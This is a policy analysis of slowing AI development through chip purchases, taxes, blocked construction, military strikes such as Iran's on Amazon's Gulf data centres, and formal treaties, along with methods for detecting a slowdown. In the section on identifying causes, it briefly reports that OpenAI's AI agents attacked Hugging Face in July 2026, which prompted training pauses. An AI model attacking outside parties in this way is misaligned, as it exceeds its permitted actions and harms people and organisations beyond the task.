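The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*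 (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE were badly impaired, and that customers lost access to servers, storage and databases. AP still described the disruption as localised and limited compared with past software failures at Amazon, some of which caused outages around the world.

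Attacks continued, damaging a second Bahrain site in April. Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos* reports that satellite images in July showed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline. By then, Amazon had concluded that it could not recover data stored only in one of its UAE zones. It has promised its next Bahrain update in early 2027, about ten months after the first strikes.

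Most customers were without service for a much shorter time. Amazon says that most of them restored backups or copied their data to other regions. The length of the disruption for users depended more on spare capacity elsewhere than on the speed of repairs. An AI company with several sites could move work in the same way if it had enough chips.

Iran has also threatened AI projects it has not attacked. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, as a potential target. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies. These warnings are the closest recent parallel to deterrence by threat, although Iran's red line was military support, not the AI's capabilities.

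Investors stayed in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in late October that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects had generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs and some delays from equipment shortages and disrupted shipping. Microsoft announced over $10 billion of Gulf technology investment to 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion worldwide that year, so the damaged sites were a small part of its business.

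The attacks changed some plans. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials were considering spreading most of the 5-gigawatt project across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings. The 1-gigawatt first phase was expected to continue with extra protection. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new commitments, but also that investors were waiting to see whether the region could attract enough customers. The war may therefore have reduced future investment, but it is too early to say by how much.

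### Repairing a data centre, replacing a chip plant

The Amazon outages suggest that a damaged data centre can take much longer than six months to restore, though continued fighting probably slowed the repairs. A company rebuilding on empty land can open even a very large site in less than two years, but it must find replacement chips and power equipment during a shortage.

A new chip plant usually takes three to five years to build. A loss of production can affect prices for longer than it affects output, as it did after the 2011 floods in Thailand. The floods hit the centre of a Thai industry that supplied about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Shipments took until September 2012 to recover, and the backup company Backblaze did not get back to its old cost per gigabyte until September 2013. Gwern estimated that the floods set progress in storage prices back by about two years and found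 no sign that manufacturers later caught up. Mergers among hard-drive makers and falling demand for desktop computers may explain part of the delay.

The table shows the estimated delay to AI from several losses, assuming compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. The estimates do not account for the retirement of old chips. Each loss of chip production lasts three years, and the resulting delay is measured at the end of that period.

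| Loss | Compute missing | Delay if methods do not improve | Delay if methods improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large data centre with 3% of the world's compute | 3% | 12 days | 6 days |
| Data centres with 30% of the world's compute | 30% | 5 months | 2 months |
| Half of new AI chips for three years | 47% | 8 months | 4 months |
| All new AI chips for three years | 94% | 3 years | 16 months |

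As with blocked construction, growth elsewhere would shrink the 3 per cent loss from a data centre to just over 1 per cent within a year, even if nobody rebuilt it. A loss of chip production would last longer.

An attack would delay the targeted developer more than the world as a whole. But even if the developer permanently lost half its compute, the delay would be only three to five months at the recent growth rate of frontier training. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a state would have to risk war for a delay that might be too short to change the outcome, and might then have to attack again.

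The loss of chip plants could cause a much longer delay, but the delay would not be proportional to the number of plants lost. If half of the world's capacity to make advanced processors disappeared, the remainder would still be about four times what AI chips used in 2025. AI companies would lose some chips while production switched over, but people who needed phones, cars and medical equipment might lose more. Gwern also expected manufacturers to respond to damage in one region by rebuilding elsewhere and expanding surviving plants, which would limit the delay to "years rather than decades".

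### Human and political costs

An attack on a data centre can kill or injure staff, and it can interrupt banks, hospitals and public services that run in the same building as AI work. In the UAE, some customers permanently lost data. Hardware is also expensive, and the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus alone will cost about $30 billion. Losing a major chip plant would harm the whole economy, and Gwern points out that slower economic growth also leads to deaths, especially among poor people.

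Escalation could do far more harm than any of this. A country that lost a data centre to a strike might retaliate against the attacker's infrastructure, or interpret the strike as the start of a larger war. If both countries had nuclear weapons, a dispute over a few months of AI progress could put millions of lives at risk.

States may respond to threats by moving data centres underground or spreading them out, as the UAE is considering. Gwern roughly estimates that building a chip plant underground would add between 25 per cent and more than 500 per cent to its cost. The added cost could slow construction slightly. But the protection would also leave rivals with fewer options for limited sabotage, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

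Private attacks on data centres or chip plants would be ineffective and could kill people, and the attackers would face prosecution for serious offences in any country. Gwern expects companies to respond to a first successful attack by protecting the remaining plants, since security costs little compared with a plant worth billions of dollars. He also argues that the people most willing to use violence over a disputed danger are likely to be those who have most overestimated it. Radical environmentalists had far more public sympathy and better-documented grievances, yet in his judgement they achieved little beyond petty arson and vandalism. Attacks would also discredit people who want to slow AI by lawful means and give governments a reason to keep information about data centres secret, making any slowdown harder to monitor.

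## What a slowdown would look like from outside

A cut in the supply of AI chips would affect chip makers' sales within months, but it could take more than a year to show clearly in the capabilities of new models, because companies first have to install the chips, train models on them and release those models. Outsiders can follow most of these steps, though their information is usually late and incomplete.

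### From chip orders to new models

A slowdown would affect chip orders first, but outsiders rarely learn their size. Deliveries appear later, as sales in quarterly accounts. Nvidia (2026) filed its accounts for the quarter to 26 July on 26 August, so investors learned of that quarter's sales between one and four months after they happened.

Quarterly sales vary a lot even without a restriction. Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* shows data-centre revenue growing 5 to 25 per cent a quarter from early 2024 to July 2026. Growth was weakest in the quarter to July 2025, when Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and strongest in the next quarter. Someone who didn't know about the licence rule could easily have dismissed the weak quarter as chance.

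Nvidia's accounts also don't cover its competitors' chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer TPUs were also more powerful, so the total computing power it shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. An outsider who watched only Nvidia could mistake a shift to other suppliers for a slowdown.

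Large customers negotiate chip prices privately, so outsiders have to infer them from server quotes and Nvidia's profit margins. Rental prices are easier to follow. Most rentals are private contracts for six months or more, which SemiAnalysis surveys monthly, and it considers one-year contracts the most sensitive to a shortage. Advertised hourly prices are the most visible but can mislead, because they often change only after contract prices have. A cloud company tends to leave its hourly price alone until too many or too few of its machines are in use, so the share in use is a better early sign than the hourly price.

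Satellite images could reveal a fall in new data centre construction long before it reduced computing power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at between just over one year and 3.6 years.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how researchers estimate each site's power and computing capacity. Those estimates don't show whether the chips are in use or what they are running. Such estimates are also hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how it analyses satellite images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies instead of publishing it.

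Nobody has a complete count of the chips in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers only ownership, so it would count a chip in a warehouse the same as one in a data centre. Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five frontier developers use, including what they rent, but these five probably use less than half of the world's total. Some of the rest could be withheld chips without anyone noticing.

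Spending is an imperfect measure of how much computing a company uses. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but a company's spending can rise because it uses more chips or because each chip costs more. Even a correct count of operations can give the wrong picture of how much AI work chips can do, because that also depends on their memory and the connections between them. Epoch AI found that, for this reason, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

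Estimates of training compute come even later, because researchers usually have to wait for a model's release. Whitfill and colleagues point out that there must be some delay between obtaining compute and deploying a model, if only because training takes time. Developers can lengthen this delay by testing a finished model for longer. Models released in a given month therefore reflect the chips developers had some months earlier.

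### How the causes differ

Prices and quantities together can rule out some explanations for a slowdown. In the table, "up" and "down" mean above or below the previous trend.

| Cause | Price buyers pay for chips | Chip shipments | Rental prices | Chips in use | Most useful further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld chips | Up | Up, or unchanged if supply is fixed | Up | Down | Chips delivered but never installed |
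| Chip tax | Up | Down | Up | Down | Tax receipts; sellers receive less per chip |
| Blocked construction | Down | Down | Up | Down | Refused permits; chips waiting for buildings |
| Memory or packaging shortage | Up | Down | Up | Down | Higher component prices; buildings waiting for chips |
| Falling demand | Down | Down | Down | Down | Cancelled orders; empty data centres |
| Voluntary pause | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Late releases from the developers that paused |
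| Diminishing returns | Little change at first | Little change at first | Little change at first | Little change at first | Releases on time, but with smaller gains |

Withheld chips and a boom are the hardest pair to tell apart. Prices and shipments both rose in the 2026 shortage, and a large buyer putting chips into storage would also have raised both. The number of chips in use rises in a boom and falls below trend if someone withholds them, but it is the least well measured of the four.

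Blocked data centre construction looks much like an electricity shortage, because both leave chips with nowhere to run. Permit decisions and court records would help to tell the two apart. Blocked construction would not necessarily lower chip prices when demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia could sell the chips to the next customer.

A voluntary pause is hard to distinguish from a failed training run or a commercial decision to wait. A developer can also move its chips from training to serving users, so even its electricity use might hardly change.

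All these comparisons require a good estimate of the trend. If the world's compute were on track to grow 2.5-fold in a year and a buyer withheld a fifth of that year's new chips, compute in use would still grow about 2.2-fold. Many people would see that as rapid growth and not notice the slowdown.

### Detecting a slowdown in capability scores

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, is probably the best public measure for this purpose because it combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index, it gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

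1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50 per cent. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Thirteen models each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI fits a straight line to their scores that rises 14 points a year, and the scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. How soon could an outsider tell that the line had become less steep?

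The standard error of a slope, which is the typical size of the error in estimating it, is

σ / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where σ is the scatter, *t* is the date of each record in years and *t̄* is the average date. For eight records spread evenly over a year, the sum is 0.86 and the standard error is about 1.25 points a year. The slope of the old trend is also uncertain, by about 0.6 points a year, so the difference between the old and new slopes has a standard error of about 1.4.

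| Slowing | New growth, points a year | Change in slope after one year, in standard errors | Time until the change equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | 1.0 | almost 3 years |
| 25% | 10.5 | 2.5 | about 10 months |
| 50% | 7 | 5.0 | about 6 months |

Two standard errors is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. At the times in the last column, an outsider would have only about an even chance of finding a significant change, and would need longer to be confident. Detection times based on Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction band are similar for a large slowdown. If growth had halved in June 2026, a typical new record would have fallen below the band after about six months.

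Even a drastic policy could fail to produce a clear signal. The rising chip tax described earlier would reach about 450 per cent in its fifth year, but if methods improved threefold a year regardless of compute, it would slow overall progress by only about 10 per cent. Outsiders might need almost three years of scores to confirm the slowdown.

A level cut would be even harder to detect because it lowers the index once without changing its slope. After a year of records, the standard error for such a drop is about 0.9 points. Withholding a fifth of new chips would lower the index by at most 2 points if supply were fixed, and by about half a point once manufacturers responded. Halving the world's compute would lower the index by about 3.5 points, enough to detect within a year. A cut of that size delays AI by about three months if methods improve threefold a year.

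### Why the wait would be longer

These calculations treat records as evenly spaced and the index as a fixed scale. In practice, the record rises in irregular steps. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and still held the record when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September. By then the trend line was 2.7 points higher. An observer could have concluded that progress had slowed, but Claude Fable 5's score was still above the bottom of Epoch AI's band for a new record, which was about 162.

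The scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift old scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points, but the later trend data give it 153.1. This 0.9-point drop is about two-thirds of the amount by which a 10 per cent slowdown would lower the index after a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed the statistical method behind the index. Researchers looking for a slowdown across that date would have to recalculate the old scores with the new method.

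Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, a gain of about 13 ECI points raises a model's expected score from 20 to 80 per cent, which is less than a year's progress at the current rate. Under the new method, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent to enter the index, so a very strong model might not be included until there are harder tests. Developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, which could hide a slowdown in abilities that the benchmarks do not cover.

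If a developer trains a better model but keeps it for internal use, progress appears from outside to have stopped even though capability is still rising. Conversely, a developer whose training has slowed can make progress look steady by releasing a model it finished months earlier.

Epoch AI's analysis of a much larger change suggests how long detection takes. It found that the index's growth rate rose by about 90 per cent in April 2024, but it used scores up to late 2025, at least a year and a half later. Epoch AI might have found the change sooner if it had been looking. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a more demanding test, which fits several curves to past scores and compares how well they predict scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it examined showed strong evidence of acceleration.

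METR's time horizons are no longer a good check on the index for frontier models. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had reached about that level. To measure longer horizons, METR would have to create longer tasks and find out how long skilled people take to complete them. Until then, a flat series might only mean that the models had reached the limit of the test. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Halving progress for six months would therefore leave the horizon less than 40 per cent below its expected value, and that difference is too small to detect with a test that is unreliable above 16 hours.

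### Finding the cause

Even if a slowdown were clear, outside observers could not tell its cause from capability scores alone. In the middle of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily slowed some of their work, power shortages delayed data centres, and several states restricted construction. Capability scores date a slowdown too roughly to separate these causes. If record scores rose at half the old rate for a year, the estimated start of the slowdown would still be uncertain by about three months in either direction. For a 10 per cent slowdown, the uncertainty would be more than a year.

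The 2024 acceleration has the same problem. Epoch AI dated it to April in its own index and to October in METR's time horizons. In a later analysis, it separated the trends before and after September, when OpenAI launched its first reasoning models. Reasoning models are a plausible explanation, but the dates alone do not show that they caused the acceleration.

OpenAI's pauses show how little an outsider might notice. After some of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped further training and tool use of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for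 release in October, according to press reports.

Yet Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, at most 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's record-setting models from September 2024 to April 2026 came out 4 to 17 weeks apart, so someone who knew only the release dates would have seen nothing unusual. The pauses might still have delayed later models or made GPT-6.2 Astra less capable.

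The best way to test whether a pause caused a slowdown is to compare developers that paused with those that did not. If OpenAI and Anthropic fell behind their own trends while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI stayed on theirs, the pauses would be a good explanation. A worldwide chip shortage should instead affect all five, especially those without long-term contracts, and chip supply was still growing quickly at the time. However, a developer that pauses may give up rented chips to a competitor, which would then progress faster than usual and distort the comparison.

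Comparing states can help distinguish delays caused by a moratorium from delays caused by power shortages. If a moratorium is responsible, projects should fall behind mainly in the states that have one, while similar projects elsewhere open on time. If a shortage of electricity or transformers is responsible, projects should be late in states without a moratorium too, and sites with their own power plants should be delayed less. Researchers would have to compare projects at the same stage of construction, because a permit freeze has little effect on a building that is nearly finished.

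Diminishing returns mean that each increase in compute improves models less than before. Researchers need estimates of training compute as well as scores to test for them. Hardware restrictions might explain a slowdown if compute fell below trend while each tenfold increase still added as many points to the index as before. They would not explain it if compute stayed on trend but each tenfold increase added fewer points. Models trained with nearly the same methods at different sizes, like the Llama and Qwen families that Whitfill and colleagues used, would give a cleaner comparison than models from different years. Frontier developers seldom publish the figures needed for this comparison.

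A restriction would be the most convincing explanation for a slowdown if the effects came in the expected order and matched the size of the restriction. Developers that lost the most compute should slow the most, after a delay long enough to train and release models. Researchers could make this test much stronger by publishing their predictions before the restriction began.

### Could a secret buyer stay hidden?

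A government or wealthy charity might prefer to buy and withhold chips without announcing it. Company accounts would reveal a very large purchase, but not necessarily the purchaser. American accounting rules require companies to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 per cent of revenue, but not to name that customer. Nvidia's *Segment Information* shows that one direct customer provided 22 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2026.

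Fortune (2025) notes that Nvidia's direct customers may not be the final users, because they include distributors and server makers. Nvidia also reports on indirect customers, who buy through these companies. TechSpot describes a quarter in which two indirect customers, buying mainly through "Customers A and B", each accounted for more than 10 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia knew who the buyer was, splitting an order among several server makers would not be enough to hide it, and the buyer would need several front companies.

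At Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, the 10 per cent threshold is about $11.6 billion a quarter, or $46 billion a year. Smaller purchases can go unnoticed among ordinary sales. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies rose from $16.1 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $40.3 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so another billion dollars a quarter would hardly have stood out. Even a customer above the threshold might escape suspicion for a while. An analyst told Fortune that Nvidia's anonymous customers had plenty of cash and would probably spend lavishly on data centres, and it is natural to assume the same of anyone who buys that many chips.

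At $40,000 per chip, $46 billion would buy about 1.15 million chips. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so running all 1.15 million would take about 2.4 gigawatts. Chips in storage would use no power, and the absence of new data centres to hold them would be a clue. But that clue could be missed, because Epoch AI's tracker locates less than half of the world's AI compute and its estimates for individual sites can be wrong by enough to hide a gap of this size. Installing the chips and leaving them idle would be harder to detect from the air, but the local utility would see that the site used much less power than its owner had reserved.

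At 72 chips to a cabinet, the year's purchases would fill about 16,000 cabinets, which a few large warehouses could hold. Keeping them secret would be harder, because suppliers, drivers, warehouse staff, insurers and lenders would all know something about the chips. Shipments across borders also leave customs records, which have already helped researchers infer smuggling. Where an export needs a licence, the seller normally has to state who will use the chips, so a buyer who had someone else falsely named as the user would be breaking the law.

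Investigators noticed both the Megaspeed smuggling case and the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme, which gives some idea of when secrecy fails. Prosecutors would have less reason to look at a lawful buyer, but OpenAI's memory agreements still drew accusations of hoarding within weeks. A buyer could perhaps hide purchases of $1 billion a year for several years. Purchases of several billion dollars a year seem likely to be exposed within a year or two, and purchases of $46 billion would probably be exposed within a few quarters.

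If supply were fixed and algorithms did not improve, purchases of $1 billion a year would delay AI by about half a day, $5 billion by less than three days, and $46 billion by about 26 days. Anyone who wanted a delay of a month or more would therefore have to spend too much to stay hidden for long.

A campaign against data centres would be easier to conceal, because lawyers and local organisers cost millions of dollars rather than billions. Residents already oppose many of these projects for local reasons, and most people in a secretly funded campaign would share those reasons. Outsiders could therefore count the blocked projects and still not know that someone who wanted to slow AI had paid for part of the opposition. Court filings, charity accounts or a former employee might eventually reveal the funder.

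## Formal compute governance compared

Buying up chips, taxing chips, and blocking or attacking data centres all slow AI by leaving developers with less hardware. Formal compute governance instead limits what owners may do with their chips, including those already installed.

The most detailed version is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the articles of a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until people knew how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement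 elsewhere would gain perhaps two years.

### How the treaty would work

The draft covers any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that much hardware.

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how the chips are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely.

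Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could limit total yearly production, so that neither could build up a large reserve and then leave the treaty. Sales of chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused.

The draft then sets compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies.

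| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would ban new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. Companies could keep offering those models to users but could not train them much further.

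A developer that needed approval would submit its code, data and an estimate of the operations required, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, so either country's inspectors could stop a fairly small training run in the other country. Neither government would accept that easily. The treaty's technical staff could exempt work they considered safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, and could let it exceed the 10^24-operation limit.

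Inspectors could check what chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training a large model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so this would let a company serve its customers but not train a competitive new model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that securely report their own use would reduce the need for inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take another two to five years to develop.

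A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours, with at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But the treaty's governing council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret site. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

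Each country would punish violations by its own companies and researchers. The council could order a country that broke the treaty to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or attack the hardware.

### Why the treaty also restricts research

A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. If they improve tenfold a year, it would match a run of 10^27 FLOP today.

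The same problem affects clusters small enough to escape monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years, they could match that run's result in 27 days if the improvement were threefold a year, or in less than a day if it were tenfold a year.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs
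- methods for training across scattered sites or avoiding the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty's staff would ban some of this research and allow the rest under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models.

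The limits on compute would already slow research if better methods depend on large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If many discoveries need only a few chips, as Barnett found, the ban would be essential but much harder to enforce, because a small group with ordinary equipment could break it.

The draft also assumes that running existing models is safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not clear those models could do enough AI research to matter. This is less certain now that coding agents do a growing share of the work at AI companies. If a finished model can improve its successor, inspectors would have to check what people use it for as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Monitoring use would be far more intrusive, and nobody knows how well it would work.

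### More chips but slower algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a less restrictive agreement called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the plan in more detail in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Plan A starts much like MIRI's treaty. The two governments take joint control of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

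After that, companies would keep training better models, up to a capability limit that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause, with AI at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Large numbers of these AI systems would then help researchers learn how to make more powerful ones safe.

Plan A allows a lot of hardware. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a response on LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in the production of computing power and an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The whole world would have about 4.6 billion by early 2032 if its stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year from 15 million in early 2026. Plan A's delay therefore comes from limits on how companies use their chips, not from a shortage of them.

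The plan tries to make most progress come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. It would require companies to publish their research, so each company would have less reason to look for better algorithms, since its competitors could use them too. But publication would also spread every improvement that researchers found. In the online discussion of the plan, one critic argued that the free exchange of ideas had driven most past progress in AI, and wanted penalties for sharing new methods. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

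Publication seems the riskier choice if the agreement might collapse. Governments can switch off chips, but they cannot make people forget an algorithm.

Alexander gives several reasons for not extending the pause much longer. Arms-control agreements often fail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and he says the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Covert projects would also have more time to succeed, and hardware and algorithms would keep improving. The world would also remain exposed to dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, including pandemics and nuclear war.

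*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because the two governments would have to decide repeatedly how fast to raise the limit on capability, and the side that was behind might disagree with the side that was ahead. MIRI's draft at least specifies who decides, and it keeps the existing limits in place when they disagree.

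Plan A's ten-year delay is a judgement about what a well-run agreement could achieve in a scenario where the American government makes only good decisions. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

### Restricting the supply of chips instead

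A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a variant called Plan A*. It would keep many of Plan A's rules but heavily restrict the supply of chips and let researchers keep looking for better algorithms. The commenter guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

That guess can be checked against the formulas for a growth cut. Suppose superintelligence is four years away and compute for frontier training would otherwise grow fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, compute could grow by about 40 per cent a year for a 15-year delay and about 21 per cent for a 30-year delay. If the world's stock of chips also had to follow the 40 per cent path, new deliveries in the first year could be at most about a quarter of what they would be on the recent trend, and the gap would widen each year.

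If algorithms instead improved threefold a year regardless of compute, freezing compute completely would delay superintelligence by only about six years. If governments waited until superintelligence was one year away, the same freeze would delay it by about 18 months. A delay of 15 to 30 years is therefore possible only if governments act early and better algorithms depend heavily on compute.

If the agreement failed, Plan A* would leave far less hardware behind than Plan A. Plan A would leave both countries with vast numbers of chips, so it also proposes mutually assured compute destruction. But it would give people more computing power for medicine, safety research and other uses that governments allowed.

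The AI Futures Project also included a longer shutdown, Plan S, as an option, and a member of the project said it might be better than Plan A. In the scenario's discussion, someone asked why governments willing to go this far would not dismantle the chip supply chain. The reply was that they might, but a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then have a much greater advantage, because nobody else would have many.

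### What the law requires now

No country's law comes close to these proposals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

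None of these laws requires a developer to get permission for a training run because of its size. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the measures in the EU, the United States and China rely on developers' own reports, and that such reports cannot replace outside verification. MIRI's ban would also start at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the two American ones, so it would apply to many developers that these laws barely affect.

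Rules on hardware mostly concern exports. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists conditions that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026. Chip makers must verify who their customers are, make sure those customers do the same, and certify the physical security of the sites. The conditions were part of the policy on selling some chips to China, so they don't create a register of chips in American data centres. The November rule on renting also applies to foreign customers.

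The bill that would make chip makers track their products' locations had not passed by early December. IFP has recommended that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute, but these are still proposals. International registers, joint inspections and limits on training are also only proposals.

### The methods side by side

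The table compares formal rules with the other methods. The delays for the first five methods assume that algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute. The figures for formal rules are the judgements of the people who proposed those rules.

| Method | Who can do it | Yearly cost | Size and duration of delay | Binds frontier labs? | Can target dangerous uses? | Reversible? | Visible to outsiders? |
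|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a fifth of new chips | Anyone with enough money | At least $86 billion at the latest sales rate | 30 days if supply is fixed, 7 once it responds; ends when buying stops | Weakly; they have contracts and can outbid others | No | Yes; the buyer can sell the chips | Small purchases can stay hidden; very large ones probably can't |
| Worldwide 50% chip tax | Governments acting together | Buyers and sellers pay roughly $140–165 billion to governments | Up to 5 weeks; a tax that rises every year has a growing effect | Yes, but they can afford to pay | Only through exemptions | Yes, by repeal | Yes |
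| Blocking 10 of 30 gigawatts | Local, state and national authorities | Millions for campaigners; much more in lost investment | 41 days in the first year, then 7 to 15 | Weakly; they can move or generate power | No | Yes, but construction takes time | Permits are public; funders may not be |
| Denying exports to China | Countries that control chips or equipment | Lost sales and enforcement | Perhaps 1 to 4 months, for China only | Chinese ones only | By buyer, rarely by use | The rules are, but new Chinese factories remain | Rules are public; smuggling is hidden |
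| Force | States | Tens of billions for a very large site, and possibly war | 2 months for 30% of data centres; 16 months for no new chips for three years | Only those it hits | By site, not by use | No | Air strikes are; sabotage may not be |
| Formal rules | Major governments acting together | Inspections, and the benefits of AI forgone | 10 years for Plan A, 15 to 30 for Plan A*, possibly decades for MIRI | Yes, if governments enforce them | Yes, better than the other methods | Mostly; lost years remain and published algorithms cannot be withdrawn | Declared sites are; covert ones are not |

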